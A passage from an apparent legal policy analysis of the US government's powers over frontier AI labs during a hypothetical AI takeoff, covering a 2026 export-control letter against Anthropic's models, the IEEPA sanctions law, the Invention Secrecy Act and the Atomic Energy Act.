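Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada, did so on June 23 in the federal court in Washington. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the judge to restore its access during the case to save its business from destruction, as Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reported.

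Lutnick withdrew the order seven days later, and no court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims. The withdrawal gave the company most of what it had asked for, so the government could argue that the judge had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Lutnick remained free to send the same letter again, and judges sometimes let a case continue for that reason.

The Export Control Reform Act also makes future orders harder to challenge, because it exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to sue federal agencies. A lab would therefore do better to argue that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, for instance its protection of speech, than to argue that officials had reasoned badly. The weaknesses in the June letter mostly concern Commerce's legal powers or the Constitution, so a court could still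 consider them.

### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order that appeared to rule out this sort of control. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review of powerful models, including classified tests of their hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to pick those partners.

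The June 12 letter went against the spirit of the executive order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing but did not legally conflict with it. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under one section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory authority. Lutnick acted under export law and did not need the order.

OpenAI, the next lab to release a major model, limited its launch without receiving a letter. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and attributed it to an official request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the administration, quotes both Altman and Axios in *The Trump Administration Has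 Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and argues that the voluntary system is now voluntary "in name only."

That judgment seems right about the incentives, though Kessler put it more gently. When a congressman asked him in July whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, he answered that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers don't follow the executive order's process, and that companies now know this.

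The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. It was still secret by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that outsiders could not determine, including which models the framework covers and whether labs may also share models with foreign governments. A lab outside the process cannot easily tell what would prompt a letter, and a court would have no published standard for judging one.

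Trump announced a new body, the "Super Intelligence Force," on October 4 after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Soon afterward one of its members, the senior Pentagon official Emil Michael, vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

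Michael's threat is broader than the June letter. Lutnick tied his order, as the company understood it, to a reported flaw in a particular product. If officials imposed a control to punish a lab for refusing to cooperate, they would need some other link to foreign military intelligence or an emerging technology. The lab could then use the Pentagon's statements as evidence, much as the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk would have undermined an order requiring Anthropic to supply the Pentagon. As with the Defense Production Act in February, though, the threat may be effective even if no one tests it.

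### Foreign staff

For two weeks in June, the letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the two models. An export control that bars foreign employees could hurt a lab more than losing its customers, and it has a stronger legal basis.

A researcher who reads training code sees source code, which the deemed-export rule expressly covers. A researcher who handles the weights has probably received technology, in *Harvard Law Review*'s view. The lab could reply that weights are more like object code, because they are numbers that a machine runs and no person can read. An employee who only types questions into the model is in much the same position as a customer. To be safe, a lab facing a letter like Lutnick's would probably keep all three away from the model.

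The lab would have to comply with the ban within hours, checking who holds a green card, closing accounts and dividing shared code. Rozenshtein warns that the ban might exclude some of the people needed to repair the flaw that worried officials. He thinks that in the longer term such rules would make it very hard for American labs to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

Losing part of its research staff could set a lab back considerably during a takeoff. If research were moving at ten times the usual pace, a two-week absence would affect work equal to about four and a half months of ordinary progress. But the lab would rely less on those researchers as its models took over more of the research. Copies of a model running experiments on a server in Virginia are not foreign persons, and the Americans supervising them need no license.

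### Training and running a model inside the company

The June order had a worldwide effect partly because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A lab that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans while a letter was in force. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, so the next letter might cut off only foreign nationals.

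The order also did not require Anthropic to stop its research. US persons could go on training models, running them inside the company and using them to design their successors, because none of that is an export. The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not cover a successor in training. Officials could name an unreleased model in another letter, if they knew about it, but that letter could not stop US persons from working on the model inside the company either. Turning customers away saved computing power, and if Anthropic had used it for research, the order might have sped that research up.

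The Export Control Reform Act restricts some activities by Americans even when nothing is exported. These controls cover work on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, help for foreign military intelligence services, and a few related projects. A lab training a general model for its own use is doing none of these things. The government could argue that training a sufficiently capable model amounts to work on biological weapons, but that would stretch a rule about weapons programs to cover almost any advanced research.

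Export law could slow a lab's internal work if the lab trained or ran its models in data centers abroad, since sending the weights there would need a license. A lab with enough machines in the United States could avoid this requirement by moving the work there. The executive order's review leaves a similar gap. Its 30-day window opens only when a developer plans to release a model to others, and its tests measure hacking ability. A model that speeds up AI research would probably be good at hacking too, but a lab that kept it private would have no release date from which to count the 30 days.

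Export controls also do not entitle the government to a copy of a model's weights, though a license application can require a company to describe its product and customers. The government can only offer to lift the control in return for access or a say over releases, as it seems to have done in June. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle because hundreds of millions of users were waiting and it had a share sale ahead. A lab that valued its private research lead above its sales would have less reason to make a deal.

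## Emergency economic powers and foreign interests in a lab

Commerce's June letter depended on the claim that using Fable from abroad was an export. A president who doubted that claim could instead use a sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets the president forbid almost any dealing in property in which a foreigner has an interest, whether or not anything leaves the country. How much of an American lab it covers depends on how broadly a court reads "any interest."

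### A foreign threat and a declared emergency

An order under IEEPA takes four steps.

1. Identify a foreign threat. It must be "unusual and extraordinary" and endanger national security, foreign policy or the economy. Under section 1701, printed in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, its source must lie "in whole or substantial part outside the United States."
2. Declare a national emergency over that threat. The president may not use the powers for any other purpose, and a new threat needs a new declaration.
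3. Find property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest."
4. Act on it. Section 1702, which OpenJurist's *50 U.S.C. § 1702* prints in full, lets the president investigate, block, regulate, "direct and compel," nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost any dealing in the property, including simply holding or using it.

A president can do all of this in a day. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran and froze the Iranian government's assets on the same day in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Willful violations carry the same maximum penalties as under export law. Anyone who obeys in good faith is immune from lawsuits for doing so, which would give a bank or cloud company told to cut off a lab strong reason to comply at once. Unlike Title I of the Defense Production Act, IEEPA has no expiry date.

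A takeoff lead fits the first step badly because the danger would come from an American company's data centers. Officials would have to describe the threat as foreign. They could point to Chinese spies trying to steal the weights or to criminals abroad using the model for cyberattacks, both of which are real dangers. They might not need a new declaration, since President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and President Trump declared one in 2019 over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information technology. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay on the June letter, the 2019 emergency is a poor basis for restricting Fable because Trump aimed it at technology coming into the country.

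Judges rarely question whether an emergency exists. In the tariff litigation, the government argued that they may not question it at all, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling the point. Judges have more room to ask whether an order deals with the declared threat. The trade court that first ruled against Trump's tariffs held that the ones aimed at drug smuggling did not deal with it, because they only put pressure on other governments. By that reasoning, an emergency over Chinese hackers would support an order to guard the weights or keep foreigners away from them, but not obviously an order to stop Americans from training a model in Virginia. Officials could argue that stopping the training would prevent the model's theft, but the same logic would let a president halt any American research that foreign spies wanted.

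### What counts as a foreign interest

Frontier labs have many foreign connections. The Japanese company SoftBank is a major shareholder in OpenAI, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. All three labs have contracts with foreign customers. When a lab runs its models in a data center abroad, a foreign company may own the building.

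Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld a freeze on the assets of an Illinois charity that no foreigner owned. It looked at who stood to benefit from the charity's money and did not require a foreigner to hold legal title. The federal appeals court in Washington took the same view of a Texas charity, the Holy Land Foundation, in 2003.

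The government had accused both charities of financing terrorism, so it claimed that their money was really for foreigners. SoftBank's position is different because a shareholder owns shares in the company, not the company's weights. Similarly, the Treasury Department's sanctions office automatically extends sanctions on a person to a company only if sanctioned persons own at least half of it. That threshold is not in the statute, and a determined administration could abandon it. But if one foreign shareholder gave the president power over everything a company owned, IEEPA would cover nearly every large corporation in the United States, and judges would surely hesitate to conclude that Congress meant that.

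More likely, each foreign connection would expose only the part of the lab it involves to emergency orders. The president could freeze GIC's shares, cancel foreign subscriptions, or order a lab to remove its weights from a foreign-owned data center. Such orders would not cover the lab's American machines, staff and customers unless a court accepted the shareholder theory.

### What a blocking order would do

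When the government blocks property, the owner keeps title, but nobody under American jurisdiction may sell, move, use or pay out the property without a Treasury license. If the president blocked all of a lab's property, banks would freeze its accounts, and it could not pay its engineers or its electricity bill. Customers could not pay the lab, and cloud companies would have to stop renting it machines. Such an order would halt a lab far more thoroughly than the June letter did, because training in Virginia and sales in Canada both depend on payroll and rented chips.

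Since 2001, IEEPA has let the president block property while an investigation is under way. It also lets the president demand sworn reports and internal papers about any property with a foreign interest, which would give officials another way to inspect a lab if the Defense Production Act lapsed.

The Constitution limits such freezes. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing an Oregon charity's assets. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where that ruling binds federal trial courts. A judge can issue a warrant within hours, but officials would first have to tell the judge what they thought the lab had done.

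The president could issue a narrower order by forbidding other companies to supply the lab. Trump tried this against the video app TikTok in 2020. His order of August 6 told the Commerce Secretary to list forbidden transactions with TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. The list, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) reproduces, would have barred American companies from:

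- distributing or updating the app through app stores
- hosting it on their servers
- speeding up its delivery through their networks
- carrying its traffic under direct contracts
- using its code in other software

A similar list for a lab would start with the cloud companies. IEEPA covers cloud services, and US sanctions on Russia already restrict some of them, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making cloud providers report foreign customers who might train powerful models. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the president could go further and require labs to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. In all these cases, the customer is foreign. TikTok was an easy target because a Chinese company owned it outright, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no such owner.

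### Information the president may not block

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials." Congress added the second exemption in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it broadened the wording to cover any "format or medium of transmission."

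Courts blocked the TikTok orders because of these exemptions. TikTok sued on September 18, and on September 27 Judge Carl Nichols in Washington stopped Commerce from removing the app from American app stores, hours before the removal was due to take effect. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked all of Commerce's restrictions on TikTok on October 30, in a separate case brought by the app's users, and Nichols did the same on December 7.

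The sanctions lawyers Jeydel and Egan (2021) explain in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* that the two judges reasoned differently. Beetlestone looked at the ban's effect. It would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with over 600 million users abroad, so it regulated information indirectly, even though its terms covered only dealings between businesses. Nichols looked at the government's purpose. In its memorandum, Commerce had named two aims, to stop Americans' data from reaching China and to keep Chinese propaganda out, and had defined the data to include "text, images, video, and audio." Nichols compared the ban to closing *The New York Times*, suggesting that the government might lawfully shut the paper for smuggling drugs with its deliveries, but not in order to stop the news.

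A lab would much prefer Beetlestone's test, because cutting off a chatbot abroad stops a huge exchange of text, whatever officials intend. Under Nichols's test, the government might avoid the exemption by writing its memorandum about cyberattacks and stolen weights and not mentioning what the chatbot tells people. A Treasury regulation also excludes from the exemption any materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A chatbot's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, so the regulation would leave nearly everything a lab sells unprotected. Nichols refused to follow the regulation because he thought it went beyond the statute, but another judge might accept it.

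A model's weights have a weaker claim to IEEPA's exemption for informational materials than its answers do, because people can't read weights as they read answers, though the Institute for Law & AI calls the question unsettled. IEEPA also withholds the exemption from exports controlled under certain older export laws. Congress repealed those laws in 2018, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 1702*, so lawyers would argue over whether controls under the newer law count. Under any reading, the exemption would not protect a lab's chips or bank accounts as such.

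The government appealed both rulings, arguing that its concern was metadata, such as users' locations and browsing histories, and that Americans could post the same videos elsewhere. President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021 before any appeals court had decided, so other judges may follow the two opinions but do not have to. In 2024 Congress instead passed a statute to act against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

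Nichols also faulted Commerce for ignoring an obvious alternative. Eight days after his first TikTok order, Trump had told ByteDance to sell the app's American business under a separate law on foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can recommend that the president block or undo them. By the Institute for Law & AI's count, presidents blocked six deals in this way between 2012 and about 2024, all involving Chinese buyers. CFIUS could force a foreign investor in a frontier lab to sell its stake or accept security conditions for keeping it. A forced sale would transfer the shares to another buyer, but it would not give the government the lab's weights or code, or stop the lab's work.

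### The tariff ruling

The most important modern decision on IEEPA concerns tariffs, but it will shape any attempt to use the statute on a lab. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had based his tariffs on the words "regulate" and "importation" in section 1702. Only three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, so the binding part of the decision rests on the statute's wording.

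Roberts found that each of the nine verbs in IEEPA's key clause lets the president do something distinct. None refers to tariffs or taxes. If "regulate" were as broad as the government claimed, he wrote, the other eight would be "wasted ink." Another point against the government was that no president had found a tariff power in the statute in nearly half a century.

The decision leaves ordinary sanctions intact. Roberts treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of the statute, and he described its verbs as covering both foreign actors and "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." That includes a lab that sells to customers around the world. An order barring the lab from serving foreigners could rest on the statute's word "prohibit," whereas Trump had to read a tariff power into "regulate." Much of Roberts's argument also depends on Congress's exclusive power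 to tax, which such an order would not involve. The Court expressly declined to say how far the power to regulate imports goes.

An order to stop domestic training or hand over a model would be a different matter because, as with the tariffs, nobody has used IEEPA that way before. The three justices who avoided the major questions doctrine still treated the tariffs' novelty as a reason for doubt. Gorsuch teased them in his own opinion, saying their "context" closely resembled the doctrine they were declining to use. A lab could therefore hope that six justices would count the order's novelty against the government, even though only three would apply the major questions doctrine.

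A lab would still have to worry about how long a court challenge takes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the lower courts paused their own rulings against the tariffs, which stayed in force for almost nine months until the Supreme Court decided. TikTok did much better because it could show that users who left during a ban would not come back, a harm that a later victory could not repair. A lab facing a halt during a takeoff could make an even stronger case for irreparable harm.

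### The Iranian assets

The Supreme Court has deferred most to a president under IEEPA in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, had studied sites for a nuclear power plant in Iran and claimed that the Iranian government owed it about $3.4 million. It sued in December 1979 and obtained court orders holding Iranian bank assets in the United States as security. In January 1981 President Carter reached an agreement with Iran for the release of the American hostages. He then cancelled the court orders, ordered the banks to transfer the Iranian assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and sent American companies' claims to an international tribunal. President Reagan confirmed the arrangement.

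The Court upheld all of these measures, and no justice disputed that IEEPA allowed the transfers. In the opinion, available on Justia, Justice William Rehnquist relied on IEEPA's verbs "compel" and "nullify" and gave Carter the benefit of Jackson's "strongest of presumptions" for a president who acts with Congress. He described frozen assets as a "bargaining chip" in dealing with a hostile country. The firm had no claim to compensation for its cancelled court orders, because the Treasury had allowed them only under a license that it could revoke at any time. IEEPA did not authorize suspending the claims themselves, but the Court upheld the suspension based on past practice.

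*Dames & Moore* comes closest to a precedent for a handover. Carter ordered private American companies to deliver property they held to a federal institution, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. A government lawyer could argue that the power to "direct and compel" any "transfer" of property with a foreign interest lets the president order a handover from a lab with foreign shareholders.

The resemblance is weak, though, because the assets belonged to the Iranian state and the American banks were only holding them. Carter was settling a dispute with Iran and did not keep the money for the Pentagon. Rehnquist stressed that Dames & Moore v. Regan set no general rules. In the tariff case, Roberts called it "exceedingly narrow" and treated it as a reason to read IEEPA's text closely.

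### Taking title

IEEPA does let the president confiscate property, which gives the government ownership, but the limits on this power weigh heavily against using it to take over a lab. Congress added the power in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The president may use it only when the United States is "engaged in armed hostilities" or a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it. He may take only the property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that he finds planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. The government may then use or sell the property.

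President George W. Bush used the clause on March 20, 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. He found that the United States and Iraq were engaged in armed hostilities and confiscated frozen funds held in the names of the Iraqi government, its central bank, two other banks and the state oil marketing company. He excluded diplomatic accounts and said the money would help rebuild Iraq.

This clause would not let a president confiscate an American lab, even in a war with China, because the lab is not a foreign person. The president could confiscate shares in the lab held by a Chinese participant in an attack, but that would only make the government a shareholder.

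The clause also undercuts the argument based on "direct and compel." If the president could order a lab to transfer its weights to the government whenever a foreigner had some interest in them, Congress would not have needed a separate power that requires an attack and covers only the attackers' property. Roberts's remark about wasted ink applies here too. IEEPA's parent statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act, supports the same reading. Its wartime provisions let the president "vest" foreign property in the government, and Congress left that word out when it wrote IEEPA for peacetime in 1977.

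An order for safekeeping would stand a better chance. The president could tell a lab to withdraw copies of its weights from foreign-owned data centers and deposit them with a federal custodian, much as the banks sent Iran's assets to the Federal Reserve. That would fit an emergency over foreign theft, and it would freeze the weights rather than take them, as long as the custodian kept the copies locked away. If government engineers ran or studied the model, the order would become a confiscation.

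IEEPA is therefore much better suited to halting a lab's activities, especially its dealings with foreigners. But the government could still use it to get a lab to agree to hand over its model. A lab with frozen accounts would need a Treasury license to pay anyone, and the Treasury can attach conditions to a license and revoke it at will. Officials could offer a license in return for a copy of the weights. Even if a judge later threw out the freeze, the government would already have the weights.

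## Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, even one developed privately. Unlike a sanctions order, a secrecy order doesn't require a foreign interest in the lab's property. It also doesn't require a declared emergency or a judge's approval. But officials can use the Act only on an invention described in a patent application, and frontier labs can keep their most valuable work out of patent applications.

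### From filing to order

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, in exchange for a description that would let a skilled person make and use it. Publishing a patent can also reveal the invention to foreign militaries, so Congress let officials withhold patents during the First World War and again in the 1940s. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended that power into peacetime. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, a private inventor's application can go through four stages.

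1. Screening. Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office check new applications against a list of sensitive technologies that the defense agencies supply. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes the 1971 list, the last readable version to become public. It covers chemical weapons, but also inflatable boats and solar generators.
2. Referral. If the Commissioner for Patents thinks that publication "might" harm national security, the office must let the defense agencies inspect the application. These include the Defense and Energy departments and any other agency the president has designated, such as Homeland Security.
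3. Order. If one of those agencies concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security," the commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. The commissioner cannot overrule the agency.
4. Renewal. The order lapses after a year unless the agency determines that the national interest still requires it.

If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency concerned can demand a secrecy order on its own, and it need only believe that publication "might" do harm.

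Secrecy orders last longer in wartime and national emergencies. Wartime orders run until a year after hostilities end, and emergency orders run until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's emergency declaration of December 1950 kept orders in force without review until March 1979. Several national emergencies are in force today, but the Patent Office still renews orders yearly, presumably because the National Emergencies Act activates only the provisions that a president names. A president who declared an AI emergency could name the secrecy-order provision, and orders on AI inventions would then last until six months after the emergency ended.

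USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), the chapter on the subject in the office's manual, describes three types of order.

- Type I covers unclassified technology with military or space uses that needs an export license. The owner may apply for patents in up to 18 allied countries. An older guide, USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), adds that the owner may also make and sell the invention in the United States.
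- Type II covers classified or classifiable information whose owner has a security agreement with the Pentagon. The owner must treat it like any other classified material, so cleared people can still work on it.
- Type III covers everything else. The owner may not tell anyone new without the commissioner's written consent, though many of these orders come with a permit that relaxes the ban.

A willful breach of a secrecy order can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the owner forfeits any related claim against the government. An owner who objects to an order must first petition the Patent Office, which forwards the petition to the agency that requested the order, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). If the petition is denied, the owner has 60 days to appeal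 to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary received only three appeals between 1958 and 1980, and the government lifted the order in each case before the secretary ruled.

The Invention Secrecy Act lets an owner claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any government use of the invention. The agency responsible for the order may settle the claim, or pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair and leave the owner to sue for the rest. The House Committee on Government Operations called the right to compensation "more illusory than real" in its 1980 report, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*. Inventors had filed 29 such claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued.

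### How many inventions are under order

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, publishes the Patent Office's yearly counts in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Officials issued 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, up from 125 in fiscal 2023 and 45 in fiscal 2020. The Navy asked for 168 of the 356. The patent attorney Steve Hansen gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025 in the 2026 video *Your patent sucks*.

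Most secrecy orders fall on inventions that the government made or paid for. Officials call the rest "John Doe" orders, and their number varies widely from year to year. FAS reported that 43 of the 85 new orders in fiscal 2018 fell on private inventors. From 2020 through 2024, John Doe orders numbered 21, 29, 1, 25 and 0. Hansen puts the 2025 figure at 18. The Patent Office received about 475,000 applications that year, according to its director's March testimony (Squires 2026), so roughly one application in 26,000 drew a John Doe order.

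The published counts do not say what the inventions are, so outsiders cannot tell whether any order covers AI.

### Two inventors against the NSA

The two best-known secrecy orders on private inventors date from 1978, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, was worried about civilians inventing strong encryption.

George Davida, who taught computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, designed a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, the foundation, Davida and a graduate student received a secrecy order, issued at the NSA's request, that allowed them to discuss the device only with federal agents. The order did not explain the danger or how to appeal. The university's chancellor wrote to the National Science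 Foundation, which had helped fund Davida's research, but the Milwaukee Sentinel printed the story before the agency could reply, and newspapers across the country followed. The Patent Office lifted the order on June 15. The NSA's director said that if Davida had simply published in an academic journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order."

The other invention was the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios. It cost about $100, far less than its competitors. Time magazine reported that the NSA offered the device's four inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and that they turned down both before the order arrived. According to a declassified NSA document, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), two of the agency's directorates saw no reason to classify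 the device. One senior official noted that it relied on well-known techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door." The operations directorate disagreed, and its view prevailed until the government lifted the order in October, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

In both cases the government lifted the order after protests and press coverage, and no court ruled on either. An inventor who attracts no attention may wait longer. David Pelton Moore, who had developed a rubber-based explosive, was under a secrecy order for just over a year from March 1956 and never learned which agency had asked for it. He told the House committee that the order ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing production.

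The committee found in 1980 that no judge had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Nestor found only one case in which inventors had properly argued that an order violated their freedom of speech. The case concerned an invention that protected aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The government had lifted the order by the time the court ruled in 2015, so the judge held that there was no longer a live dispute over speech.

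### Trade secrets and forced filings

The Invention Secrecy Act affects inventors who want patents. Moore needed a patent to attract investors, and the Phasorphone's makers were about to sell a device that any buyer could take apart. A frontier lab has less reason to seek a patent because its customers never receive the weights or the training code. If the lab patented a training method, it would have to publish the method and would lose its exclusive right when the patent expired, whereas it can keep a trade secret for as long as nobody else works it out. The weights would probably never appear in an application, since an applicant has to explain how to make the invention but doesn't have to supply a finished copy.

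Labs do patent some of their work. Google holds a patent on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but its researchers had described the design in a public paper, and a secrecy order cannot make published work secret. Nestor argues that patent law now encourages such publication, because since 2013 inventors have been able to publish anywhere in the world and still apply for an American patent within a year.

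A lab that applied to patent one component of its training recipe could still be barred from discussing much of the rest. According to the Patent Office manual, a secrecy order covers the invention itself, including details that the application leaves out, and any other application that contains a significant part of the invention.

The Invention Secrecy Act does not let the government make a lab file a patent application. The omission looks deliberate, since Congress did require disclosure in the Atomic Energy Act, which obliges anyone who makes certain nuclear inventions to report them if they do not apply for a patent. Officials could learn the lab's methods through the information powers of the Defense Production Act, but that law does not let them file a patent application in the lab's name. They also could not simply classify the methods. President Carter's 1978 order on classified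 information barred officials from classifying private research unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, and later presidents have kept a similar limit.

Federal research funding gives the government a better route. Companies that invent something under a government research contract generally have to report it, and the government can often take title if they do not pursue a patent. It could then file an application itself and place it under a secrecy order. This rule would not cover the inventions behind a finished model that a lab sells to the Pentagon, because the lab is not doing government-funded research. The House committee noted that it was unsettled whether a license alone gives the government the "property interest" that lets an agency demand an order on its own.

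Officials could also bargain for a patent filing, perhaps by offering to lift an export control. But officials with that much leverage would do better to ask directly for secrecy or the model weights.

### What a lab could still do under an order

If a lab did apply for a patent on a method that made its AI research much faster, officials could order it to keep the method secret. The Act penalizes publishing or disclosing the invention, or applying for a foreign patent, without permission, but it does not forbid the owner to use the invention. Being allowed to use the invention was of little help with the Phasorphone, because selling the device would have shown buyers how it worked. An AI lab could keep training models with its secret method and could probably sell access to them, because a chatbot's answers do not normally reveal how the company trained it. Publishing the weights would be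 riskier, because other researchers might infer the method from them.

The order would cause the most disruption inside the company. Under a Type III order without a permit, the lab could not explain the method to new employees, or to existing ones who did not already know about it. If a foreign colleague in the United States already knows the method, the lab must not tell that person that the order exists, and must report the colleague's name and the date of the disclosure to the Patent Office. A research team could therefore include people who did not know that the method they were working with was secret.

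These rules would slow a lab that relied on people to spread its ideas, but a lab would rely on people less during a takeoff. The ban applies to telling a "person," and a copy of the lab's own model is not a person, so the lab could apparently give the method to thousands of copies and let them continue the research. The government might argue that running the copies on rented machines discloses the method to the cloud company, but that argument would not apply to a lab that used its own data centers.

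The process may also be too slow. Six months passed between Davida's patent application and the secrecy order on it. A lab working at ten times the usual pace would make about five years of ordinary progress in that time. An agency that already knew what to look for could act much faster.

### Inventions made by AI

If AI systems begin to produce inventions in bulk, the Act would seem to cover far more inventions. A patent application for an improved missile seeker designed by an AI model would face the same screening as any other. But the screeners might struggle to keep up. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes a former patents commissioner who said that secrecy work involved only "a few dozen" of the patent office's 10,000 or so employees.

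An American patent needs a human inventor, as a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). An AI's invention could still be put under a secrecy order, because an agency's decision to demand one does not depend on whether the invention deserves a patent. The Patent Office's commissioner confirmed this to the House committee in 1980, and the office holds that an order stays in force even if the applicant abandons the application. Compensation does depend on patentability, because the right to claim it begins only when the office finds that it would grant a patent if there were no order. A lab that filed for an invention its AI had made alone could therefore be forbidden to discuss it and have no right to payment under the Act.

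A well-advised lab would not file patent applications for inventions made by its AI, since it could expect neither a patent nor compensation. The Invention Secrecy Act would therefore cover less of the lab's research as the AI did more of it.

### Access to the method

A patent application gives the government a written account of how the invention works, detailed enough for a skilled engineer to reproduce it. The defense agencies may read it before deciding on a secrecy order. Patent Office rules in 1979 required the agencies' reviewers to agree to use what they read only to administer the Invention Secrecy Act, but the Act also provides payment when the government uses an invention as a result of the inventor's disclosure. An application for a lab's training method would give officials the know-how it describes, but no weights, code or control of the lab's systems.

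The Invention Secrecy Act would be more useful against a lab that wanted to share its lead. If the lab had applied for a patent and then decided to publish its method, license it abroad or give it to rivals so that nobody pulled too far ahead, a secrecy order could block this within a day of the agency's request. The lab could still use the method itself, so the order would protect its lead in an AI takeoff, which the government might have wanted to end.

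## Nuclear secrecy law and privately developed knowledge

Secrecy orders apply to patent applications, so a lab can avoid them by not filing. Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, information about nuclear weapons and the materials for them is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who developed it never sought a patent or took government money. The Act currently barely applies to AI labs, but it shows how far Congress has gone to control a new technology, including privately produced knowledge. Anyone drafting an emergency AI law would probably start from it.

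### The monopoly of 1946

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) set up a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it control of four things.

1. Plants. The commission became the sole owner of every facility for producing fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. The only exceptions were research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.
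2. Material. All fissionable material in the country, existing or future, became the commission's property. It could let a university or company keep some, but nobody else could hold title. After 60 days, possession without permission was a crime.
3. Inventions. Congress barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked the old ones. Inventors who did not apply for a patent on a related discovery generally had 60 days to send the commission a full description, and the commission could take the invention.
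4. Information. Nobody could pass on what the Act called "restricted data" with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it would be used that way. The maximum penalty for intentional harm was death.

The government owed compensation for what it took. The commission set the amount, and an owner who thought it too low received half and could sue for the rest. The commission could occupy the property as soon as it filed a condemnation petition in court. An AI statute like this one would give a president congressional authorization for the taking, which Truman lacked in the steel case.

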